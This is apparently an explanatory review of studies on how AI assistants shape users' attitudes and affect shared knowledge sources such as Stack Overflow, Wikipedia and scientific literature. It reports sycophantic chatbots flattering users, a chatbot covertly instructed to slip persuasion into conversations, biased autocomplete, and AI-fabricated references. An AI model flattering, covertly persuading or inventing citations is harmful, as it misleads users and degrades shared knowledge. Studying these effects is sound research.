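*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with suggestions that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the side the suggestions favoured. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

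*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested the kind of summary that Agarwal and Sen's browser extension removed. It showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on a debated issue, some with an AI summary and some without. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but did not shift policy support more. Summaries can therefore keep people from visiting other sites and change what they think, at least for the few minutes between reading a page and answering a survey.

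The researchers in these experiments chose which way the AI would lean. Flattery is less deliberate, because ordinary chatbots do it and its direction depends on the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. People who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

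*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that missing group. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn at random from thirty that ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to make the decision alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more. The ordinary chatbot did flatter users, offering 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. If flattery works as many people fear, users who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

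People who used a chatbot ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82 per cent expected people to move apart. The chatbot with extra flattery brought people together less, but it did not push them apart compared with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and keep the useful information.

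Batista and Griffiths (2026) report a rather different result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their 557 participants had to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. Of the people with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those whose chatbot gave random examples that fitted the rule. The ordinary chatbot also increased people's confidence, about as much as a chatbot told to be agreeable did.

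Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly logical user could go wrong here. Suppose that 100 examples fit the true rule, and that 10 of those also fit the user's narrower guess, such as "even numbers going up by two". Each of these 10 has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn if the narrow rule is true, but only a 1 in 100 chance if the broad rule is. A user who starts at 50:50 should be 91 per cent sure of the narrow rule after seeing one of them, and 99 per cent sure after two. This reasoning is sound if the examples are random, because nine out of ten would contradict the guess if the broad rule were true. But if the chatbot chooses examples to match the user's guess, they will match it whichever rule is true, so they give the user no information about which rule is right.

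The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, partly because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared a chatbot with an unbiased source of examples. A chatbot could easily be better than nothing and much worse than an unbiased source. The tasks also differed, because people choosing an investment already had a full description of the choice and could treat the chatbot as a second opinion, while people guessing the rule depended on it for all their new evidence. Confidence rose in both experiments but accuracy rose in only one, so asking users how sure they felt would not show whether a chatbot had made them more accurate.

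### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

All these experiments presented people with the relevant topic and measured the result within minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) investigated what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

The team built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the platform for paid tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and perhaps come to trust it. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to three groups.

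For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had access to a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. If a conversation touched on money, jobs or a similar subject, the chatbot was to slip in a sentence or two against the user's view of the policy, at most once per conversation and only where it would seem natural. Another 1,106 people had the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The team paid people in all three groups for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

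Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up easily and few Americans have firm opinions about it. They had expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the platform's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered the topic, and it had come up in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

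Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The team also estimated that, in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7).

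The covert argument may not have had any effect. The interval for the 0.034 runs from just below zero to 0.069. The team used a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the direction the chatbot argued and so needs weaker evidence. The p-value was 0.025, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. The team also detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment.

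The team had registered in advance both the one-sided test and the comparison between the covert group and the other two groups combined. Combining those two groups was reasonable, because they had used identical chatbots up to that point and their attitudes differed by only 0.009 SD. The evidence that the effect is small is much stronger than the evidence that it exists, since even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

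Timing is a weaker part of the comparison. The survey measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert group might have last encountered the topic weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey for four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. They therefore can't say how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

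People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, all by about 0.12 SD. They didn't use it any less during the study, but they were being paid to use it. A company that pushed harder would presumably put users off more.

### Two calculations

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone in the covert group, including the 40 per cent who never met the topic. If the instructions had no effect on those people, the remaining 60 per cent must account for the whole difference:

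effect per exposed person = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The division also assumes that the instructions were the only reason the groups differed in how many people encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues also did a stricter version of the calculation, counting only people whose chatbot had argued the side it was supposed to. Among people who took the final survey, that share was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group than in the others, and the resulting estimate was 0.068 SD.

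Rare exposure explains only a small part of why covert persuasion did so much worse than the overt conversation, a factor of about 1.7. The overt effect was about 10.5 times the covert effect of 0.034 SD, and still 6.3 times the effect of 0.057 SD among people who met the topic. Another likely reason is that each covert mention was short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Forgetting may also have contributed. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, though these people chose what to talk about and may differ from the rest in other ways.

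Additional mentions also did not seem to make people more persuaded. The team used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The 0.057 figure is therefore a rough average for people who encountered the topic at least once, and multiplying it by the number of conversations would be a mistake.

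The second calculation concerns the value of a baseline. In the final survey, 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 from the other two answered the questions. If answers varied by one SD and nobody had asked these people anything beforehand, the formula at the start of this section would give

standard error = √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040

Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income six times before the treatment began, so they could adjust for each person's starting view. They reported a standard error of 0.018. Without the earlier questions, it would have been 0.040, and the interval would have run from about −0.04 to 0.11, which includes both no effect and an effect three times as large as the estimate. Getting back to 0.018 would then have required nearly five times as many people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Recruiting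 10,000 more people would cost far more than asking the first 2,566 a few questions in advance.

### What is left after a few weeks

During the four weeks of familiarisation, Velez and colleagues also ran a shorter experiment on all 4,423 people who had enrolled. For about a week, the chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account whenever the subject came up. Participants had been paid to bring it up. The team then kept asking participants the same questions for nine weeks.

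| Weeks after the first survey | Overall shift towards the chatbot's view (SD) | Less agreement that scientists consider social media harmful (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.065 |

The standard errors are about 0.04, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the effect roughly halved in three weeks and had almost disappeared by the ninth week. The effect on the belief about what scientists think faded more slowly until the eighth week. The team did not register this experiment in advance and tracked five beliefs, so the effect on this one may have lasted longest by chance.

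The effects of chatbot conversations about politics faded in much the same way in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that claimed to support one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Talking to a chatbot that claimed to support the other party but agreed with them reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 11 per cent. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. The exception was among people whose chatbot had claimed to support their own party but disagreed with them. They still placed their party 3.9 points further from their own view on a 100-point scale than they would otherwise have done, down from 5.4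 points.

In both experiments, the longest-lasting change was in a belief about what other people think. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the possibility would be worth testing because people decide what to trust partly by judging what experts and their own side believe, and few surveys measure these judgments.

Repeated conversations with a chatbot might have effects that a single one doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. The flattering chatbot left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one, and no less humble about them. People usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but the flattering chatbot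 reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives.

A survey about facts would not detect an effect like this. The effect may still change what people later believe, because someone who asks a chatbot instead of a sister will be exposed to the chatbot's errors and won't hear the sister's objections. *Tailored to you* (2026) suggests a similar effect. Over five days of asking for advice, its 992 participants sought advice and shared information differently depending on whether the chatbot was personalised to them.

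Education researchers have more experience of measuring what people know, and they can take the AI away and set a test. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students practised with no AI, with unrestricted AI, or with AI that guided them through the work. The guided students did not score consistently higher during practice. On the last quiz without help, they scored 23 points higher than those with no AI (interval 5 to 39). On the final exam, they scored 14 points higher (interval −3 to 31), so the results are consistent with anything from no lasting benefit to a large one.

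AI can also leave people knowing less. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested how well people remembered a set of documents after working with them. When they had plenty of time, those with AI throughout averaged 2.03 on recall, compared with 2.99 for those without it. This was a single session, and only a much longer study could show whether months of such work leave people knowing less about their field.

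Pooling shorter studies doesn't fill that gap. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found average gains in knowledge and skills of about 1.02 SD in studies that lasted more than eight weeks and 0.39 SD in those that lasted one to four. Study length was not randomised, so the longer studies may have found larger gains because they had better teaching materials or used AI more actively as a tutor, not because the benefits grow with time.

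### Two readings of a small effect

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. A survey experiment guarantees a long conversation on the chosen topic, but ordinary users rarely raise that topic and become suspicious of a chatbot that keeps raising it. Their own design also made persuasion easier, because the topic was one on which opinions should be easy to move, the platform prompted people to discuss economics, and everyone was paid to keep talking. A real campaign on abortion, which came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations on the platform, would have had far fewer opportunities to persuade people.

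This result may not generalise, because the experiment covered one issue and one panel. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited took part, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically active than registered voters in general. They knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The chatbot's arguments were only a sentence or two long, and the team had not trained either model to be more persuasive. The most important limitation is that support for a basic income is a preference, which can't be true or false. The experiment measured deliberate persuasion, so it provides little evidence about factual errors, people who stop checking things for themselves, or a slow drift in what everyone takes to be true.

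The first reading is convincing for covert political persuasion through a chatbot's instructions, but not for the charity's mistake. The chatbot had to wait for an opening to bring up basic income, and then argue against an opinion the user already held. A patient who asks how long eye drops keep has raised the topic, wants an answer and probably has no opinion to defend. In these respects the patient is more like a user in the overt conversation, and has less reason to resist.

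Suppose 1 per cent of the country's 500,000 glaucoma patients ask the agent this question, and the wrong answer raises the share of them who believe "six weeks" from 20 to 70 per cent. Across all patients, that is a rise of half a percentage point (0.01 × 50), or the 2,500 extra people imagined at the beginning. An experiment that gave the agent to a random half of all patients would need about 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this rise, while an experiment among patients who ask the question would need only a few dozen. A small average effect therefore doesn't show that nobody was seriously misled.

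The charity could not knowingly give patients the wrong figure, but it could run the smaller experiment with an invented medicine, tell everyone the truth at the end, and learn how readily people accept a number from its agent. Neither version would count the relative whom a patient told or the clinic that reprinted the guide. If the relative or clinic passed the error to patients in the other group, the two groups would become more alike and the measured effect would shrink. This is one reason some researchers randomise whole regions instead of individuals.

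## Natural experiments on shared sources of knowledge

Researchers can't split the world's population between two versions of a shared resource like Wikipedia, so they mostly estimate AI's effects on such resources using natural experiments, which are events outside their control that expose some people or places and not others. Most of this research uses the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

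A shared resource can lose volume without losing quality, and it can keep growing while fewer people contribute to it. Researchers therefore can't tell from a count of new posts whether the posts got worse, or from a count of visits whether anyone stopped contributing.

### Comparing two changes

Suppose the glaucoma patients' forum had 100 new questions a week before the charity launched its agent, and 70 a week a year later. Forums might have been losing users anyway, so the agent may not have caused the whole fall. Over the same year, new questions on a forum for people with arthritis, whose charity has no agent, fell from 100 a week to 90.

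| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma forum (agent launched) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Arthritis forum (no agent) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −20 |

This method is called difference-in-differences. It uses the arthritis forum's fall of 10 to estimate what would have happened to the glaucoma forum without the agent, and attributes the other 20 of the glaucoma forum's fall to the agent. Anything that affected both forums equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. Researchers often compare proportions instead, which here gives 70/90 = 0.78, a fall of 22 per cent.

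The estimate is right only if the two forums would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Researchers can't test this parallel-trends assumption directly, because they can't observe what would have happened without the launch. They can check whether the forums moved together before the launch. They can also repeat the calculation for an earlier "placebo" date, when nothing happened, and see whether the result is close to zero. If the glaucoma forum had been losing five more questions a year than the arthritis forum all along, a quarter of the −20 would have nothing to do with the agent. Passing these checks makes the assumption more believable, but something else could still have affected only the glaucoma forum in the month of the launch.

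When no single site is a close enough comparison, researchers can build one with the synthetic control method. They find the weighted mix of many candidate sites that best tracks the affected site before an event, then use that mix to estimate what would have happened without the event. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) applied this method to visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, using the 1,000 most popular websites as candidates. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer daily visitors than the mix predicted, a loss of 12 per cent. The mix's close match to Stack Overflow's earlier traffic is weaker support for this estimate than it seems, because the data began only in September 2022. With about 90 days to match and 1,000 websites to choose from, some mix would probably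 fit well by luck. The study's version of the method discards many of the candidates, which makes a lucky fit less likely but still possible.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Anyone can read Stack Overflow's archive for free, and AI companies have used it to train their models. PPC Land published counts of new questions from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
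| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Programmers asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. These counts can fall later because the database leaves out deleted questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but a later count found 3,314, probably because people had deleted some questions in between.

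Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT existed, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the old decline with the new one. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22 per cent fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, but had no comparison group to show how much of that drop would have happened anyway.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were about mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. The others were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, for users in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 per cent over the first six months (95 per cent interval roughly 5 to 24), and the gap had reached about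 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone the average fall was 10 per cent, and the evidence was weaker.

To account for the earlier decline, the team estimated the gap separately for each week before the release, allowed each site its own trend, and repeated the analysis with data from 2019 onwards. The raw numbers also suggest a break, since weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year and then fell by about 20,000 in six months.

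Moderation is another possible cause. Stack Overflow has long had a reputation for hostility to newcomers, and PPC Land cites research in which 49 per cent of a sample of new users' posts ran into obstacles such as closure or silence. This long-standing hostility can't easily explain a sudden drop, though it may have made people more eager to leave once they could ask a chatbot. A sudden drop could come from a new policy, such as Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT's answers within a week of the release, which would have removed some posts and perhaps discouraged others. Three of the four comparison sites belong to the same company network, so the comparison would largely cancel out a rule change across the network, but not a change on Stack Overflow alone.

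The newest study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers a much longer period. It analysed about 2.3 million questions on 30 programming languages and found that by November 2025 the number of questions was about 80 per cent below the earlier trend. This design, called an interrupted time series, compares a site with its own past, which allows for the decline that was already under way. A fall this steep is hard to explain without chatbots, but the 80 per cent also includes any effects of other changes over those three years, including changes in search engines and moderation.

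### Whether the lost questions mattered

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign in the first six months that chatbots were replacing only repeated beginners' questions, which the public archive could lose with little harm. Duplicates make up only about 3 per cent of posts, too few to explain the fall in posting. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, though they should have improved if bad questions were disappearing. Posts by people with more than 100 earlier contributions fell by about 15 per cent relative to the comparison sites.

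The studies disagree about newcomers. In the same analysis, posts by first-time users fell by only 8 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for people with between one and 100 earlier posts. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. The two results may be compatible, because one study measured experience by earlier posts and the other by days since joining, but nobody has settled the question.

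Han and colleagues used a language model to rate a random sample of 54,600 questions about Python, the site's most popular programming language. Over three years, the share rated basic fell from about 33 per cent to 7 per cent, while the share rated advanced rose from 15 to 54 per cent. These ratings deserve some caution because the test of the model left out the questions that were hardest to judge. Four people labelled 324 questions for the test, and the team kept only the 124 on which all four agreed. A separate measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code people posted, rose by only about 5 per cent relative to its earlier trend.

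The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen even though their share rose. The whole site received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If the Python shares applied to all questions, about 16,700 a month were advanced in 2022 and about 1,800 (54 per cent) in December 2025. On this rough calculation, the site lost nearly nine-tenths of its advanced questions, and their share rose only because basic questions declined faster.

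Basic questions may also be more valuable than they sound, because many people can use the answers and answering them is a common way for learners to start contributing. Votes measure what readers found useful and the model's ratings measure difficulty, so the average vote can stay the same while the average question gets harder.

### Sixty-six placebo launches on Reddit

Burtch and colleagues also looked at programming communities on Reddit and found no decline. They suggested that social ties protect a community, because a chatbot can replace an answer more easily than a group of acquaintances. For both sites, however, they compared each topic with itself a year earlier, so any longer-term trend remains in their estimates.

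*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) made a stricter comparison between 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as legal advice and technical support, and 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot can't replace. The study counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release and in the same months a year earlier, to cancel out seasonal swings. Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4 per cent.

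They then reran the analysis on 66 earlier dates. For the advice groups, the average placebo result was close to zero, which supports the main finding. In six communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, posts fell by 18.3 per cent after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). Without the placebo dates, a researcher would probably have attributed this fall to ChatGPT, but the same calculation gave a fall of about 18 per cent a year, on average, before ChatGPT existed. Grief and relationship groups had also been growing faster than the hobby groups before the launch. Comparing social and factual communities at the launch would partly measure that earlier difference in growth, which makes the theory about social ties hard to test with these data.

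The 3.4 per cent limit is partly luck, because the estimate happened to be above zero. If the estimate had been zero, an interval of the same width would have included a fall of about 8 per cent, close to the 8.3 per cent that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for Reddit advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that their design could reliably detect only falls of about 14 per cent or more.

AI-written posts could also have replaced human posts without changing the total. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts and compared the change in average scores between the two kinds of community, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice groups. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points for human posts to have fallen by 8.3 per cent. The upper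 end of the interval exceeds 5.1 points if the AI posts came from models that are harder to detect. The AI-written share of comments did not rise more in the advice groups, although the two detectors could barely recognise comments written by some of the models.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this size could account for every published estimate, including the 25 per cent on Stack Overflow. That claim goes further than their evidence, which is about drift in Reddit communities. The Stack Overflow study compared the site with others over the same months and checked their earlier trends. Stack Overflow has also since lost nearly all its new questions.

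### Wikipedia's readers, editors and new articles

Wikipedia's readers and contributors are mostly different people, so one group can shrink without the other shrinking immediately. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were roughly 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. In a statement quoted by FlowingData, it attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* also reports the Foundation's concern that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

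The Foundation discovered the fall only after correcting its count. In May 2025 it noticed unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human. heise online's *Wikipedia* explains that some of these visits came from bots designed to evade the Foundation's detection systems. Slides by the Wikimedia Foundation attribute 35 per cent of page views to bots. If one bot view in ten were counted as human, the Foundation would record 68.5 human views in every 100 instead of 65, which is 5 per cent too many. An error of that size in the later year alone would hide most of an 8 per cent fall. Stricter detection could also create an apparent fall if the Foundation applied it to only one of the two years.

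Comparisons over longer periods give different figures because they count different pages. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, reports that total page views have fallen by 9 per cent since 2016, while internet use grew by 83 per cent. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles that editors consider essential and found 26 per cent fewer views across eight languages than in 2016–19. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43 to 85 per cent, while views of biographies and geography articles held up much better. The ranking of topics by decline was nearly the same in every language.

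That pattern fits the idea that people now take technical questions to chatbots. But English fits the idea poorly, because it lost the least of the eight languages even though English speakers adopted chatbots heavily. The baseline also ends three years before ChatGPT's release, so the comparison includes years of change in phones, social media and Google. Villa suspects that AI is the largest cause but does not draw a firm conclusion. In some languages, articles that had gone longer without an edit lost more readers. In English, views fell by 34 per cent for the least recently edited tenth of articles and by 7 per cent for the most recently edited tenth.

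Studies with a comparison group have found smaller effects, mostly for earlier years. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions. Views rose after ChatGPT's release even in languages whose speakers had access to it, though generally by less than in the others. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles within Wikipedia and found that those resembling ChatGPT's own output lost views relative to the rest. This comparison rules out causes that affected the whole site equally, but articles that a chatbot can easily imitate may also be easy for a search engine to summarise. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found only a slight fall in views in some scientific categories in late 2024 and left the cause open. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews this work and describes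 the evidence for a fall in views after ChatGPT as only loosely suggestive.

The evidence of harm to contributions is even weaker. The twelve-language study found no effect on the number of edits or editors. The comparison of similar and dissimilar articles found inconclusive evidence of fewer edits, particularly to new articles. Editors may react more slowly than readers, since long-time editors may well keep going even if fewer people visit their pages. The loss may come later, because fewer visitors means fewer people who might start editing.

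AI has meanwhile made it easier to add articles. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, at settings that wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of older articles. One detector flagged 5.4 per cent of the new articles, or 4.4 per cent after subtracting the false alarms. The team treats this as a lower bound because the detectors also miss some AI text. Flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles as a whole, and far fewer links to other pages.

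The team read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight advertised something, such as a small business, and eight pushed a political view. Others seemed to come from knowledgeable people using AI as a writing tool, and a few writers said they were translating. People who write advertisements have little reason to add footnotes whatever tool they use, so the AI may not have caused the poor sourcing. Volunteers had put warnings on most of the 45 and had deleted some. The number of new articles can therefore stay steady while the volunteers who check them have more work, and neither page views nor edit counts would measure how well they keep up.

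The Wikimedia Foundation is responding to falling page views before researchers have agreed on the cause. When it introduced its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation called the falling page views and Google referrals and the growth in bot traffic "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). A guide to the plan in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, lists a target of keeping the fall in page views from Google below 10 per cent by the end of December.

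### Scientific papers with AI's vocabulary

The volume of scientific writing has kept growing, and some of it is now written with AI's help. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated how much by counting words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "additionally". The share of papers containing "additionally" grew by at most 9 per cent in any year up to 2022, then by 20 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

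To estimate how many papers such jumps represent, Gray assumed that growth would have continued at the fastest rate seen in any year before ChatGPT. On that assumption, about 849,000 papers in 2024 would have contained at least two of eight marker words. The actual number was 1.58 million, a surplus of 731,000, or about 12 per cent of that year's papers. The jump could also have occurred if the database had started indexing more full texts, so Gray checked papers mentioning red, blue or yellow for comparison and found a surplus of only 0.6 per cent.

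Other sets of marker words gave surpluses as low as 2.4 per cent. Gray's conclusion that AI helped with more than 10 per cent of papers relies on the higher results, which is reasonable because a paper can contain AI text without any of the chosen words. Some authors had also begun avoiding the best-known markers in spring 2024, after researchers publicised them. But people may pick up the same words from what they read, which would make the estimate too high.

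We can learn little about human participation from these counts because, like the samples of web pages, they don't distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI wrote. Authors' statements don't help much, since fewer than 500 papers acknowledged using such tools in 2023, when surveys suggested that a quarter or more of researchers had tried them for writing.

A change in vocabulary also does not mean that the science has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining about 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025, in five fields from mathematics to the health sciences.

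Editors and reviewers have traditionally taken good prose as a sign of careful work, partly because writing well takes effort. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this still holds. More complex writing went with better publication outcomes in papers written without AI, but with lower assessments from expert reviewers in papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Researchers with weak results may rely on AI more heavily, so the finding doesn't mean that AI made the research worse. Either way, reviewers who use style to decide which papers deserve attention will choose badly, and they now have more papers to choose from.

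### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are a more direct measure of quality, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies. Topaz and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The proportion of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues examined a similar number of papers from four collections and estimated that about 147,000 fabricated references appeared in 2025 alone.

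The second total is 36 times the first. Differences in field, publication type and method may explain some of the gap. A missing reference can be an invention, a typing error, or a real paper that the search failed to find. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, an initial search flagged 464 suspicious references, but human checkers confirmed only 30 as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported a rate of 17 per cent in 50 surveys of research on language models. Most of those cases came from faulty extraction of the reference lists, and a later version of the paper corrected the rate to about 0.14 per cent.

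The increase in fabricated references is much better established than how common they are, because each study applied the same method to successive years. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from 0.28 to 2.59 per cent in one year. At the main computing education conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

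None of these studies has a comparison group, but that matters less here than in the studies of Wikipedia, because page views have many causes and were already changing. Papers with invented sources were very rare in 2023, and AI is the only obvious reason for a tenfold rise. A fabricated reference shows that nobody looked up that source before publication, but the paper's findings may still be right. Most papers have no fabricated references.

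### Running out of comparisons

A comparison site is useful only while the technology does not affect it. Suppose the arthritis charity launches its own agent in the second year. The table shows both forums, assuming that without any agents each would have lost 10 questions in the first year and 20 by the third.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma forum | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Arthritis forum | 100 | 90 | 40 |
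| Either forum with no agents (unobservable) | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| True effect on the glaucoma forum | | −20 | −60 |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | | −20 | −20 |

The true effect has tripled, but the estimate hasn't changed, because most of the damage now occurs in both forums and the subtraction cancels it. If the damage had been equal in both forums, the estimate would be zero.

This is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped their comparison in May 2023, although they had post counts up to spring 2024. By then, capable models were available in Russia and China, and models had become much better at mathematics. They regard even their early estimate as a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites probably had ChatGPT already. Gray's review of AI-assisted writing supports this, since researchers in China and Russia used such tools heavily despite the official blocks.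 The Stack Overflow estimate still held when the team left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

Even when everybody has a technology, researchers can compare the areas it affects more with those it affects less. Han and colleagues found that the number of questions fell in all 30 programming languages, but fell faster in those with a larger archive for models to learn from. This is good evidence that AI was involved, because a general dislike of the site's moderators would not obviously drive away Python programmers faster than Fortran programmers. The comparison can't measure the total effect, because AI affected every language.

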